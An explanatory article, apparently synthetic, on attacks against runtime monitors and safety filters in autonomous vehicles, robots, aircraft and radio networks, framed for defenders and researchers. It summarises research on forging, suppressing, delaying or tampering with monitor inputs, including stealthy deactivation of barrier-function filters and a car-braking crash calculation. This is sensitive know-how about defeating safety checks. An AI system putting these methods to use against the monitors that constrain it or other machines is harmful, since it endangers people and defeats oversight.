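# How runtime monitors and automatic safety responses can be attacked in autonomous systems

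## What do runtime monitors and automatic safety responses do?

A runtime monitor checks a running system against a stated rule and reports violations. In many autonomous systems, the report triggers a safety response, which is an automatic action such as braking, flying home, shutting down or refusing a request. The monitor, the safety response and the switching logic between them form the safety layer. Aircraft, cars, drones, industrial plants and AI agents all have such layers, under many names. Control engineers often call them run time assurance.

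Engineers add a safety layer because they cannot check everything beforehand. Formal verification covers every possible execution of a specification rather than of the program that actually runs, while testing covers only some of the real program's behaviours. In *Monitoring, Checking, and Steering of Real-Time Systems*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2002) present runtime checking as a bridge between the two, since a monitor has to check only the current run. In *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems*, Hobbs, Mote and colleagues (2022) stress the practical benefit that developers can change the main controller, or replace it with a neural network, without verifying the safety layer again.

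### One signal through the safety layer

Early monitors could only report violations. MaC, a framework from the University of Pennsylvania, inserted probes into a running program, translated the readings into events, compared the events with formally stated rules, and raised an alarm when the program broke one. In 1999, Sokolsky, Kannan and colleagues proposed feeding the result back into the program in *Steering of Real-Time Systems Based on Monitoring and Checking*. They called this steering and described it as "external alteration of the system's behavior in response to a deviation from requirements".

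They expected the system to be mostly correct already, with steering occasionally retuning a parameter or adjusting the state of one component. Even so, they required that the system be unable to ignore a steering action or undo it by overwriting the changed value a moment later. They also warned that an action at the wrong moment can do harm, so each action has a condition that determines when it may run.

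Kim and colleagues built the extended system, MaCS (Monitoring and Checking with Steering), and tested it on an inverted pendulum, a pole hinged to a motor-driven cart that falls over unless the motor keeps moving the cart beneath it. The control program sends the motor a new voltage every 20 milliseconds. An untried controller computed that voltage, while a safety controller with known properties was ready to take over.

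The signal comes from two sensors, one for the cart's position and one for the pole's angle. Neither measures speed, so the checker estimates it by subtracting the previous reading from the new one and dividing by the length of the control cycle. Positions and speeds together make up the state estimate. The rule check then tests whether the cart is clear of the ends of the track and whether the voltage is within a range that is safe for the present state. If either condition fails while the untried controller is in charge, the checker decides to switch controllers and sends a steering action to a small piece of code inside the control program. That code carries out the response just before the program next reads the voltage, replacing the untried controller with the safety controller. For longer runs, the experimenters added a second steering action that returned the system to normal operation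 by restoring the untried controller after a fixed period.

The untried controller behaved well for a while and then got stuck on one random voltage. In every run MaCS detected the fault and the pole stayed up. But the full cycle of monitoring, checking and steering took 320 milliseconds on average, and about 16 faulty commands reached the motor in that time. Kim and colleagues traced the delay to a communication buffer meant for larger volumes of data, and preliminary results without it brought the cycle down to 20 milliseconds or less. They also considered holding back each command until it had passed the check. This would stop every faulty value from reaching the motor, but a slow monitor would then slow down the whole system.

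Designs differ most in the last step, returning control. Hobbs and colleagues distinguish unlatched layers, which return control as soon as the violation condition clears, from latched layers, which hold the response until a separate release condition is met. That condition may be a fixed time, a particular position, or a reset under human supervision. A brief disturbance can therefore have a long effect if the layer is latched.

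### Simplex and the safety filter

The pendulum's checker reacted when the current state or command broke a limit, which may be too late for heavier or faster machines. *Steering of Discrete Event Systems*, by Easwaran, Kannan and Sokolsky, therefore defines steering as predicting violations and preventing them, which requires at least a limited model of the system. Because of momentum, an action that breaks no limit now can still lead to a state from which failure is unavoidable. *Human-AI Safety* (2024) treats this as the fundamental problem of safety-critical control.

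Hobbs and colleagues give the example of a car travelling at 100 miles per hour, two feet from a wall, which has not yet hit the wall but cannot avoid it. They therefore distinguish the constraint set, which contains every state that obeys the rule now, from the smaller safe set, which contains the states from which the system can keep obeying it with its actual brakes. For a car at speed v and distance d from the wall, with a constant maximum braking rate a, the safe set is v² ≤ 2ad. If a is 6 metres per second squared, the car can safely travel at up to 15.5 metres per second at 20 metres from the wall, but only 11 at 10 metres. A car doing 13 could therefore stop in time from 20 metres but not from 10, so judging whether it is safe depends heavily on the measured value of d.

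The Simplex architecture, on which the pendulum experiment based its design, has three parts: a capable main controller that nobody has fully verified, a simpler fallback controller, and a decision module that switches between them. *A Software Architecture for Dependable and Evolvable Industrial Computing Systems* (Sha, Rajkumar and Gagliardi, 1995) describes its original purpose, which was to let factories and defence systems upgrade software while it ran. Redundant computers that vote on each output do not allow this. If engineers upgrade a minority of the computers, the majority outvotes the improved version, and if they upgrade the majority, a bug in the new version determines the output.

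In *Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns* (Sha, 2008), the decision module rejects any command that might lead to instability and accepts every other command without having to check that it is correct. The paper's real-world example is the Boeing 777, whose sophisticated normal controller should keep the aircraft within the range of states that a secondary controller can stabilise. The secondary controller uses control laws from the older Boeing 747, which have more than 25 years of service.

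Simplex guarantees that the system stays where the fallback controller can hold it, whatever the main controller does. For this guarantee, Sha writes that designers have to verify that faults in the complex software cannot corrupt the simple component or the switching software, that the simple component runs on time, and that it works correctly despite every fault in the assumed fault model. The 1995 report adds that the state of the plant must be observable. These conditions concern faults, but a forged sensor reading can defeat the observability condition while every component works as designed.

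A verified fallback controller can be hard to build, particularly when the physics is nonlinear. *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* (Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues, 2021) shows how to do without one. At each step, an unverified fallback controller generates a sequence of commands that starts with the main controller's proposed command. The decision module accepts the sequence only if it is permanently safe, meaning that the system would stay within its limits throughout the sequence and however long the last command is repeated afterwards. Otherwise, the module continues with the sequence it stored earlier. The paper proves by induction that the system stays safe, since it starts with a safe sequence and the module replaces that sequence only with another safe one.

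This safety theorem assumes nothing about either controller, but it requires a correct decision module, a safe initial sequence and, in practice, an accurate model of the system and its disturbances. Mehmood and colleagues point out that safety alone is trivial to achieve, because a module that rejects every new command satisfies the theorem, for example by keeping a drone on the ground. They therefore prove a second theorem, on transparency, which guarantees that the main controller's command goes through at every step if that controller issues only commands from which recovery is possible and the other controller and the decision module are optimal. False alarms remove this second guarantee.

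A safety filter usually intervenes more gently. It passes safe commands and alters unsafe ones before they reach the actuators. In the version that Hobbs and colleagues call active set invariance filtering, the filter solves a small optimisation problem at each moment:

minimise ‖u − u_des‖² subject to a(x)u + b(x) ≥ 0

u_des is the command requested by the main controller, u is the command that the filter sends, and x is the state of the system. One or more constraints specify which commands should keep the system in its safe set, and the filter picks the one nearest to u_des. The guarantee holds if satisfying the constraints does keep the system in that set, and if every state in the set has at least one available command that satisfies them. Filters also differ in how often they intervene. *Backup-Based Safety Filters* (2026) compares three designs by the set of states in which the filter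 stays inactive.

*Runtime Enforcement of Hybrid System Properties* (Sarwar, Pinisetty and colleagues, 2026) illustrates these edits with a cruise-control example. A car starts at 10 metres per second, 95 metres behind another that travels at a steady 50 kilometres per hour, and the rule requires a gap of more than 10 metres. Without the enforcer, a faulty controller accelerates too much and the car gets too close. With the enforcer, the first command to accelerate takes effect 0.29 seconds late. The enforcer then inserts a command to hold speed at 5.22 seconds, suppresses another acceleration at 9 seconds, and inserts a deceleration shortly before 11 seconds. The gap stays above the limit, and no fallback controller takes over.

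### When the response takes full control

The F-16 fighter's Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) has one preset manoeuvre, which is to roll until the wings are level and then pull up at 5 g. While the pilot flies, the system keeps predicting the path the aircraft would follow if the manoeuvre began now, and compares it with a digital terrain map plus a buffer. When the predicted path meets the terrain or its buffer, the system takes control and flies the manoeuvre.

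Hobbs and colleagues describe a May 2016 case in which a student pilot lost consciousness in a turn at nearly 9 g. The aircraft fell from above 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in less than ten seconds. Auto GCAS recovered the aircraft less than 3,000 feet above the ground, while the instructor was still shouting over the radio.

The designers ranked preventing collisions third among their requirements, after doing no harm and not interfering. The pilot can interrupt the manoeuvre or turn the system off. The system also deliberately acts late. The developers tested when pilots felt they had to pull up, and used the results to decide that an activation is not a nuisance if less than 1.5 seconds remain before it would be too late to recover without scraping the ground.

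Once the aircraft has cleared the terrain, the pilot flies on. Other responses end the journey, and the safe choice depends on the machine. Mehmood and colleagues suggest that a car could pull over and stop, and that a drone could head for the nearest emergency landing place. Fixed-wing aircraft cannot stop in the air, so they suggest that a swarm could fly in non-intersecting circles until a human intervenes. A Boeing 777 running on its secondary controller also keeps flying safely, but with reduced function.

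When an automated vehicle cannot or should not continue its trip, the safety response is meant to bring it to a stable stop that reduces the risk of a crash. Engineers call this state the minimal risk condition. The vehicle may stop at the roadside or in its own lane. The risk is minimal only relative to what the vehicle can still do, so a car stopped in a lane of fast traffic may still be in considerable danger.

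### Wrong reports and broken monitors

A monitor can raise a false alarm (a false positive), reporting a violation when the system has broken no rule and is not about to, or it can miss a real violation (a false negative). Moving the monitor's threshold usually makes one error rarer and the other more common, and the right balance depends on the response the monitor triggers. Hobbs and colleagues contrast lift doors, which may reopen needlessly but must not close on a person, with Auto GCAS, where a needless manoeuvre interrupts the mission and can itself cause harm. One pilot in a study of Auto GCAS expected that a single false pull-up would make pilots switch the system off, which would leave them with no protection. Developers estimate both error rates from ordinary operation and tests, so the estimates are a poor guide to how often the monitor will err when someone picks the conditions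 to cause an error.

The monitor may also stop working altogether. A fail-open system then lets actions proceed unchecked, while a fail-closed system blocks them. Auto GCAS leans towards fail-open, since its requirements forbid an automatic recovery while a supporting subsystem has failed, leaving the pilot to fly on unprotected. Black-Box Simplex is closer to fail-closed. If its decision module cannot finish checking a new command in time, the system rejects the command and runs the stored sequence instead. An attacker who can break the monitor can therefore remove the protection from a fail-open system or interrupt the work of a fail-closed one.

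### What makes the layer attractive to an attacker

The safety layer has authority over the main controller by design. Sokolsky and colleagues insisted that the system be unable to ignore or undo a steering action, and in Simplex the decision module makes the final decision on every command. Anyone who can influence the monitor's report can therefore change how the whole system behaves without touching the main controller, however well its developers have secured it.

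The layer also acts fast, and often without review. The pendulum's control cycle lasts 20 milliseconds, and Auto GCAS acts only in the last second and a half. A pilot who is awake can interrupt the manoeuvre, but only after it has begun, and many machines have no one on board who could interrupt.

Finally, the layer depends on accurate inputs. A safety filter checks its limits using estimates of the system's state. The filter described in *SEO* (2023), for example, corrects a car's turning commands using the estimated distance and angle to an obstacle. If those estimates are wrong, a filter that calculates correctly will still respond to an obstacle that is somewhere else or does not exist. Designers know that accidental faults can cause this problem. Hobbs and colleagues note that a failed navigation unit must not lead Auto GCAS to roll the aircraft upside down and pull it into the ground,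 and they describe checks that components are still sending signals and that the values fall within a reasonable range. These checks catch a dead or wildly wrong sensor, but a forged signal that arrives on time with a plausible value passes both.

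## How can an attacker turn a safety response into harm?

An attacker can influence a safety layer by forging a plausible sensor reading, hiding a real danger from the monitor, slowing the monitor down, changing its rules, or triggering it so often that people stop relying on it. These attacks need different kinds of access, and the harm they do depends heavily on the system's state at the time.

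### Five kinds of attack

A false-trigger attack makes the monitor report a violation when nothing has broken the rule, so the safety response runs. The attacker must be able to push one of the monitor's inputs across its threshold while still passing the plausibility checks on that input. *Anywhere, Any-Stymie* (2026) tested this on a tactical autonomous vehicle running its normal production software, using remotely activated malware in the vehicle's LiDAR, a sensor that measures distances with laser pulses. The vehicle made an emergency stop when the malware induced a sensor error, and it abandoned its mission when the malware inserted false objects into the data.

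In a suppression attack, the attacker keeps the monitor from reporting a real violation. This is usually harder than causing a false trigger, because the attacker has to corrupt every input that would reveal the danger for as long as it lasts. There must also be a danger to hide, which may come from bad luck, a mistake by the main controller or a second attack. In the same vehicle tests, suppression ended in a collision with a real obstacle. *Anywhere, Any-Stymie* classes the collision as "fail-dangerous". It classes the emergency stop and the aborted mission as "fail-safe" because both left the vehicle intact. The "fail-safe" label is fair for a supervised test, but an emergency stop in fast traffic could cause a crash.

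An attacker can delay or overload a monitor without tampering with its inputs, by using up processor time or communication capacity that the monitor shares, or by crashing something it depends on. *Restart-Based Fault-Tolerance* (2017) points out that the Simplex architecture's guarantee holds only if the decision module and the fallback controller run correctly in every control cycle, so a crash of the operating system beneath them breaks the guarantee. An attacker could also flood the monitor's communication channel to cause the kind of delay that a buffer caused in the pendulum experiment. Overloading a fail-closed layer has the same effect as a false trigger.

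Tampering means changing the rule, the threshold or the response itself, which requires write access to where the system stores them. *Risk Analysis and Policy Enforcement of Function Interactions in Robot Apps* (2021) describes a test in which malicious code in an ordinary-looking monitoring package raised a robot's speed limit. The robot then moved too fast to detect an obstacle and hit it. Separate hardware makes such access harder to get. *S3A* (2012), which uses Simplex to defend against malware in the main controller, builds on a design that puts the decision module and the fallback controller on a separate processing unit.

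Repetition requires a trigger that the attacker can easily set off many times. An unlatched layer then switches back and forth, and *Dynamic-Weighted Simplex Strategy for Learning Enabled Cyber Physical Systems* (2019) lists sudden transitions between controllers as one of the main problems of Simplex even without an attacker. A latched layer avoids the switching but loses more time to each trigger. Repetition can also target the operator. If needless interventions lead someone to turn the layer off, as one pilot expected with Auto GCAS, the attacker gets the result of a suppression attack without deceiving the monitor about a real danger. Some designers limit repetition directly. *Distributed Attack-Resilient Platooning Against False Data Injection* (2024) describes a controller for vehicles that follow one another closely and share their acceleration by radio. One of its conditions is meant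 to limit how often emergency braking occurs, and an attacker has to compromise two neighbouring vehicles to cause the braking.

### When the response is worse than carrying on

Many false alarms cost only time. Duracz, Chandy and colleagues (2020), in *The Assurance Monitor Pattern*, warn of something worse, namely that false positives can make a system unstable that would otherwise have stayed safe and stable. The general condition is easy to state. Let x be the true state of the system, R(x) the harm to expect if the safety response runs from there, and M(x) the harm to expect if the main controller carries on. A trigger does harm when

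R(x) > M(x)

Monitors rarely make this comparison. They check whether the estimated state breaks the rule, and their designers have decided in advance that if it does, responding is better. That is usually right in a real emergency, where M(x) is so large that even a rough response is an improvement. In a false alarm, M(x) is close to zero, and any harm the response causes would not otherwise have happened.

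A good fallback can limit an attacker to causing inconvenience if it is safe in every state from which the attacker can trigger it. *Analyzing Attacks on Cooperative Adaptive Cruise Control (CACC)* (2017) recommends that convoys of radio-linked cars use controllers that degrade gracefully. It argues that if detection triggers the fallback and the system effectively revokes the attacker's access, then "temporarily degraded service is the best possible attack". This may not hold if the fallback itself is unsafe, which can happen in two ways.

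The fallback may start outside the region from which it can recover. *A Distributed Simplex Architecture for Multi-Agent Systems* (2020) describes a common design to prevent this, which shrinks the region by the furthest the state could move in one time step so that the system switches to the fallback slightly early. With a protective policy in *Robustness to Adversarial Attacks in Learning-Enabled Controllers* (2020), attacks found at least 22.93 per cent fewer unsafe states on every benchmark. The policy could not prevent all of them, possibly because momentum had already made some falls unavoidable.

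A false trigger alone rarely produces this case in a well-designed Simplex system. The decision module normally switches near the edge of the recoverable region, so an earlier false alarm leaves the fallback with more margin. The attacker therefore has to do something else as well, such as corrupting the data the fallback relies on, delaying the switch until the margin is gone, or first bringing the system into a state the designers did not allow for.

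Bao, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Not an Accident*, show how to do the last of these with humanoid robots and without any false data. The safety filters they study require a robot that has come too close to an obstacle to move back towards safety at a set rate. But the filters optimise only the current step, so a filter can resolve one conflict while moving the robot to a position from which no permitted command avoids the next. The right settings also vary with the task and the room, and nobody has a general method for finding them.

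The attacker in this study is an ordinary user of the robot. For example, while the robot is carrying medicine to a hospital patient, a visitor asks it to fetch a glass of water on the way. Each task is harmless on its own, and the robot can complete the delivery if it goes directly to the patient. After a carefully chosen detour, it approaches from a position in which the filter can no longer keep it safe, and it may collide with someone or fall over while trying to recover. Bao and colleagues wrote a program that searches for such detours and found successful attacks on all seven filter designs they tested. The program also made a real Unitree G1 robot collide during a task. They assume that the robot's scheduler accepts inserted requests and do not study how an attacker would get one accepted.

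An attacker can also create a real danger that the fallback is too weak to handle. Al-Eryani (2026), in *Runtime Assurance Under Measurement Attack*, simulated a mobile network in which an attacker's devices put extra load on one cell. The devices forged nothing, so no authenticity check could have exposed them. The monitor correctly switched to the fallback, which kept the network within its limits when the devices added up to 2.0 sessions per period but failed at 5.0.

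The response can also protect the property the monitor watches but break a different one. *Crowd Vetting* (2020) analyses a group of robots following a target. Each robot moves away from neighbours that come too close, so malicious robots can position themselves to push the others away from the target. The others may avoid every collision but still lose the target. Tan, Ong and colleagues (2024), in *Safety of Linear Systems under Severe Sensor Attacks*, cite an earlier attack in which forged speed readings caused a car's anti-lock brakes to intervene, which could make the driver lose control of the car.

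Two further studies suggest that such conflicts are hard to eliminate through design. Chen, Xiao and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Interventions against Adversarial Patches in an Open-Source Driver Assistance System*, simulated several safety mechanisms in a widely used driver-assistance system under attack. They found that timely interventions helped prevent accidents but also conflicted with one another, a problem that designers need to resolve. *Secure Control of Connected and Automated Vehicles* (2024) tests what happens at an intersection when a defence against fake vehicles wrongly classes a real one as fake and reacts. Between 95 and 99.96 per cent of the runs stayed free of collisions, depending on the accuracy of the onboard vision system, so up to one false alarm in 20 ended in a crash between real vehicles.

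### Braking for an obstacle that is not there

A simple calculation shows how a correct response can cause a crash. The numbers are illustrative. Two cars drive one behind the other at 30 metres per second (108 kilometres per hour). An attacker makes the first car's monitor report an obstacle, and the car brakes at 8 metres per second squared. Its stopping distance is

30² / (2 × 8) = 56.25 metres

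The driver behind takes 1.5 seconds to react and covers 45 metres in that time. The second car then brakes at 6 metres per second squared and travels another 75 metres before it stops, for a total of 120 metres. The first car travels 56.25 metres before it stops, so the cars collide if the gap between them is less than 63.75 metres.

Drivers often learn to stay two seconds behind the car in front. At this speed, a two-second gap is 60 metres, which is 3.75 metres too short, so the second car hits the first at 6.7 metres per second (24 kilometres per hour). With a one-second gap, the cars collide while both are still moving, and the second is travelling about 15 metres per second faster than the first.

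In general, if both cars travel at speed v, the follower reacts after a time t and brakes at rate b, and the first car brakes at rate a, then the follower needs a gap of

vt + (v²/2)(1/b − 1/a)

With the figures above, a two-second gap is enough at any speed up to 24 metres per second (86 kilometres per hour). The same false alarm would cause a crash on a motorway but not on a city street at 15 metres per second. If the first car braked only as hard as the second, a gap of 45 metres would be enough.

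If the obstacle had been real, full braking would very probably have been right, because being hit from behind at 6.7 metres per second is bad but hitting something solid at up to 30 is much worse. With no obstacle, braking causes a crash on a journey that would otherwise have been safe. The first car's safety layer has still done its job, since it kept the car's distance from everything in front and its rule did not cover the distance behind. Accidental false alarms happen at more or less arbitrary moments, many of them when the road behind is empty, but an attacker can wait until the car is on a fast road with another car close behind.

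### What a safety proof assumes

The first car may have had a mathematically proven safety layer. A typical proof for a safety filter begins with a function h that measures the safety margin: it is positive inside the safe set, zero at the edge and negative outside. The filter permits only commands that keep the margin from shrinking too fast. In the version that works in time steps, the condition is

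h(next state) ≥ (1 − γ) h(present state)

where γ lies between 0 and 1. If γ is 0.1, for instance, the margin may shrink by at most a tenth in each step, so it never becomes negative. Control engineers call h a control barrier function.

Such a proof covers only the property that h describes. If h measures the distance to obstacles ahead, the theorem remains true throughout the crash in the example. The proof also requires the command to satisfy the condition for the system's true state, as *Computationally Efficient Safe Control of Linear Systems under Severe Sensor Attacks* (2025) explains, but the filter has only an estimate of that state. Engineers can add a margin for small estimation errors, and Tan and colleagues list several ways to do so, but these methods assume that the error is bounded or follows a known probability distribution. An error introduced by an attacker need not do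 either. The proof is then still valid but does not apply to the machine on the road, because one of its assumptions has failed.

### Deactivating a safety filter

Arnström and Teixeira (2024), in *Stealthy Deactivation of Safety Filters*, study attacks on the state estimate that a safety filter uses. In their set-up, sensors send measurements to an observer, a program that predicts each measurement and uses the difference between the two to correct its estimate of the state. An anomaly detector raises an alarm if a measurement differs from the observer's prediction by more than a threshold δ. The attacker sits between the sensors and the observer.

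The attack requires extensive access and knowledge. The attacker must be able to replace the measurements with any values and evaluate the safety margin at the estimated state. They must also know the current estimate, the detector's threshold, the measurement function and the observer's gain, which sets how strongly it corrects its estimate. An attacker who cannot read the estimate directly must run a copy of the observer, which requires a model of the system and its starting state.

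Arnström and Teixeira call a filter deactivated when the state estimate makes it accept a command that would be unsafe in the true state. The attacker keeps every reported measurement within δ of the prediction, so the detector never goes off, and chooses the measurement within that limit that raises the estimated safety margin fastest. Each correction to the estimate is tiny, but they all move it towards the middle of the safe set, so the estimated margin gradually becomes larger than the true one.

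They tested this in a simulation of an object that moves along a line and must not pass a certain point. The main controller demanded full acceleration towards that point throughout. The object crossed the limit within the three simulated seconds, while its estimated state stayed inside the safe set and the anomaly detector raised no alarm. The filter kept working when the false measurements were random but of the same size, so the direction of the error mattered more than its size.

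Deactivation does damage only if a dangerous command follows, and in the simulation the controller was already issuing one. Arnström and Teixeira describe the attack as the first of two steps, followed by altering the command. They also propose a detector that measures how consistently the errors point towards the interior of the safe set. In the simulation, it would have caught the attack after about 0.2 seconds. These results all come from one very simple system.

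*Data-Driven and Stealthy Deactivation of Safety Filters* (Arnström and Teixeira, 2024) describes an attack that requires much less inside knowledge. The attacker doesn't know the system's dynamics, its safe set or the observer's gain, but can see the measurements, the commands and the observer's predictions, and can still alter the measurements. The attacker learns a substitute model from recorded data. Because the filter kept the system safe during the recording, the attacker can also roughly estimate the safe set from the recorded states. Using this model, the attack made an inverted pendulum leave its safe set despite the filter. The method also applies to filters that don't use control barrier functions. According to the paper, the attack would be impossible if the observer's estimate always matched the true state exactly.

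### The mirror case

Both papers cover only suppression, but the same reasoning works in reverse. The attacker could choose, within the detector's tolerance, the measurement that lowers the estimated margin fastest. Because the equations are symmetric, the maximum push that a false measurement can give the estimate is the same in either direction.

The filter from the first simulation shows what would happen. Let d be the distance to the forbidden point and v the speed towards it, in the simulation's own units. The strongest acceleration or braking available is 1, so the safe set is v² ≤ 2d. While the object is moving towards the point, the filter's condition reduces to

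u ≤ (2d − v²)/v − 1

where u is the acceleration. Suppose the object is really at a distance of 1 with a speed of 0.5. The formula then permits any acceleration up to 2.5, which is more than the motor can deliver, and the filter does nothing. If false measurements bring the estimated distance down to 0.25, the upper limit becomes −0.5, and the filter makes the object brake at half strength. At an estimated distance of 0.125 it brakes fully. Below that, no available command satisfies the condition, and what happens next depends on how the designers handled an unsolvable problem.

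This attack would need only one step, since the filter itself issues the harmful command. The direction detector that Arnström and Teixeira propose would also miss it, because that detector raises an alarm when errors point consistently inwards, and these would point outwards. A version that checked both directions should catch them. However, the attacker has to shift the estimate from the true margin to the point where the filter reacts, so systems that work close to their limits are easier targets.

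With a single boundary, the false estimate makes the filter overcautious. The property it protects still holds, so any harm comes from something the filter does not consider, such as the car behind. The attack can be more dangerous when there are boundaries on two sides. Suppose a filter keeps a car between the edges of its lane, and false data place the car half a metre too far to the left. Near the left edge, this offset causes a false trigger, and the filter turns the car right although there is still room. Near the right edge, the same offset suppresses the filter's response and lets the car go half a metre too far.

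Nobody appears to have published an analysis of attacks that make safety filters of this kind intervene when they shouldn't. The nearest work concerns simpler responses, such as the anti-lock brakes that Tan and colleagues mention, or automatic braking for false obstacles. The gap matters because one promising defence could make these attacks easier. Tan and colleagues design a filter for systems in which the attacker has corrupted enough sensors to make several states plausible. It requires a command that satisfies the safety condition for every plausible state. *Secure Safety Filter* (2025) tests a filter built for severe sensor attacks on a drone. The filter kept the drone out of unsafe regions with one of its two sensor units under attack. This is a strong defence against attacks that suppress the safety response. But if an attacker can add one plausible state near the edge of the safe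 set, a filter that accounts for every plausible state must react to it.

### When two situations give the same readings

Better algorithms cannot always resolve this difficulty. A car might have two distance sensors, one of which an attacker may control. If one sensor reports 60 metres and the other reports 20, the obstacle could be at either distance, depending on which sensor the attacker controls. The readings are the same in both cases, so any rule that relies on them must make the same decision in both. If the car should brake for an obstacle at 20 metres but not at 60, the rule will either brake unnecessarily in one case or fail to brake in the other. A third sensor that the attacker does not control would resolve the ambiguity by majority vote.

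Al-Eryani proves a general version of this argument for run time assurance. The setting is a mobile radio network, where a learned controller shifts load between cells and a monitor switches to a verified fallback before any cell becomes overloaded. The monitor uses measurements from users' handsets, which an attacker can buy and control, and counters inside the base stations, which the attacker cannot forge.

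The model is linear. The state x, a list of n numbers, is the load in each cell relative to its target, and it changes from step to step according to

x(k+1) = A x(k) + B u(k) + w(k)

y(k) = C x(k) + v(k) + a(k)

where u is the controller's command, w and v are disturbances and measurement noise, and y is the list of measurements, one per channel. The attack a can add any values at all, but only on a fixed set of at most q channels. A system is observable if its measurements over time determine its state uniquely. It is 2q-sparse observable if it remains observable after the removal of any 2q channels. In symbols, for every set Γ of 2q channels,

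rank [C₋Γ ; C₋Γ A ; … ; C₋Γ Aⁿ⁻¹] = n

where C₋Γ is the matrix C without the rows for the channels in Γ. The semicolons mean that the blocks are stacked on top of one another.

The theorem covers monitors that interrupt the main controller only after the state leaves a permitted inner region. With no measurement noise and no reaction delay, such a monitor can guarantee safety against every attack on q channels if and only if the system is 2q-sparse observable. For a single directly measured quantity, this requires at least 2q + 1 sensors, which is why the car fails with two sensors but not with three.

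The factor of two arises because the attacker needs to corrupt only half of the channels that show a drift. If the condition fails, the state can drift in some direction that shows up on only 2q channels. The attacker controls q of these and cancels the drift there. The drift still shows on the other q, but those readings could equally come from a harmless true state with an attack on those q channels instead. Since both explanations involve only q corrupted channels, the monitor could not tell them apart even with unlimited computing power or perfect knowledge of the attacker's method.

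Control theorists already knew that 2q-sparse observability decides whether the full state can be recovered under attack. A monitor needs less, because it has to know only on which side of the safety limit the system is. If H x is the quantity that the limit concerns, the weaker condition is that, for every set Γ of 2q channels,

N(A, C₋Γ) ⊆ ker H

The left side contains the directions that the remaining channels cannot detect, and the right side contains those that do not affect H x. Whatever the attacker can hide must therefore be irrelevant to safety. In a simulated ring of six cells with eight channels, the full condition tolerates one corrupted channel, or two if the safety limit concerns only one cell and three if it concerns the total load.

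Al-Eryani then simulated an attack on two channels of that ring, which tolerates only one attacked channel when every cell has a limit. Any load deviation above 1 counts as unsafe. The monitors differ in how they handle the set of states consistent with the readings.

| What the monitor acts on | Hands over to the fallback | Leaves the safe set | Largest deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| One consistent state, chosen by the attacker | never | step 16 | 52.9 |
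| An ordinary least-squares estimate | step 14 | no | 0.770 |
| Any disagreement between consistent states | step 5 | no | 0.228 |
| The worst consistent state | step 13 | no | 0.580 |
| The worst consistent state, from out-of-date readings | step 18 | step 16 | 18.5 |

The ordinary estimate survives, so the attack does not make every monitor miss the danger. But if the attacker controlled the other two channels, a harmless state would produce the same readings, and every monitor that switched here would switch in that case too. The monitor in the last row uses the same rule as the one above it, but its delay makes it hand over two steps too late.

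Acting on the worst consistent state is the best available rule. Without noise it never misses a violation, because the true state is always among those it considers. But as Al-Eryani points out, an attacker who can drive the system to the point where the monitor reacts still decides when the fallback runs. The paper describes this as exchanging a safety failure for a loss of availability. That is a good exchange in a radio network, where the fallback makes the network less efficient for a while. If the fallback is full braking at 30 metres per second, however, it may itself cause a crash.

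The same proof shows why an error rate from ordinary testing does not bound the risk. Suppose a monitor misses one violation in 1,000 when faults occur at random. With ten violations a year, the operator can expect one miss in a century. But an attacker who has found readings that hide a violation can use them every time, and the monitor will then miss every violation. Al-Eryani contrasts this with an earlier analysis that derives a bound on failure from a monitor's measured error rates. That bound is sound for random errors but not for those an attacker causes, which have no fixed rate. According to *Failure Analysis of Safety Controllers in Autonomous Vehicles Under Object-Based LiDAR Attacks* (2025), designers of automatic emergency braking for road vehicles make a similar assumption, typically expecting detection errors to be brief and unrelated to one another.

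Comparing reports from more sources does not help if they all depend on channels the attacker controls. Al-Eryani tested a proposal in which software agents score one another's trustworthiness by how well their reports agree. When one agent was wrong, its score dropped from 1.00 to 0.02. Under the attack, every agent processed false data correctly, so their reports still agreed. No score fell below 0.48, while the load deviation reached 35.1.

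How far the result applies beyond radio networks is partly an open question. The proof covers any system that fits the linear equations, but real vehicles and networks fit them only approximately. The simulations use small models, and the work is a preprint by a single author. The attacker must also be able to drive the system in the hidden direction, which was impossible in 5 of the 14 configurations tested for this, and must have a very accurate model of the system. When the model had an error of 1 per cent, traces of the attack appeared on channels the attacker did not control, and the monitor detected the attack in 92 per cent of trials. With an error of half a per cent, it detected the attack in 76 per cent.

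## What has happened with aircraft collision avoidance?

Most of the attacks described so far took place in simulations or supervised tests. The Traffic Collision Avoidance System (TCAS), a safety layer on airliners, has also given false alarms in service, to crews who were about to land. TCAS detects aircraft that come too close and gives pilots instructions to climb or descend. It works independently of air traffic control, so it can catch controllers' mistakes as well as pilots'. Since 2005, international rules have required a system of this kind on all aircraft that weigh more than 5,700 kilograms at take-off or may carry more than 19 passengers.

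### How TCAS measures distance and raises an alarm

TCAS sends radio queries to nearby aircraft. Each aircraft has a transponder, a radio that answers such queries automatically, and the answers include its altitude. TCAS has no independent reading of that altitude, but it does measure the distance itself. A modern transponder waits exactly 128 microseconds before it replies. If the reply arrives a time ΔT after the query, the distance is

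R = (c/2)(ΔT − 128 µs)

where c is the speed of light, and the division by two accounts for the trip out and back. Each microsecond therefore corresponds to about 150 metres, so a reply that arrives after 188 microseconds comes from an aircraft 9 kilometres away. TCAS also estimates the direction of the reply, though only roughly. It can manage with a rough estimate because it orders only vertical manoeuvres.

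The system gives two kinds of alert. A traffic advisory warns the crew that another aircraft may become a threat. A resolution advisory, which normally follows some seconds later, orders a manoeuvre such as a climb or a descent. Both depend mainly on how soon the aircraft would be at their closest. Longo, Strohmeier and colleagues (2024), in *On a Collision Course*, set out the full conditions. For two aircraft approaching each other, the main one comes down to

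(R − D²/R) / S ≤ T

where S is the closing speed and T is the warning time. D is a minimum distance, which makes the alarm go off even when the aircraft are closing very slowly. Between 5,000 and 10,000 feet, T is 40 seconds for a traffic advisory and 25 for a resolution advisory, and D is 0.75 and 0.55 nautical miles. Two aircraft closing at 400 knots would therefore get the first alert 4.6 nautical miles apart and the second about 15 seconds later, at 2.9. TCAS also checks that their altitudes are close or converging. It orders a manoeuvre only if it predicts that they would otherwise pass with too little height between them. If both aircraft have TCAS, the two systems agree by radio on opposite manoeuvres.

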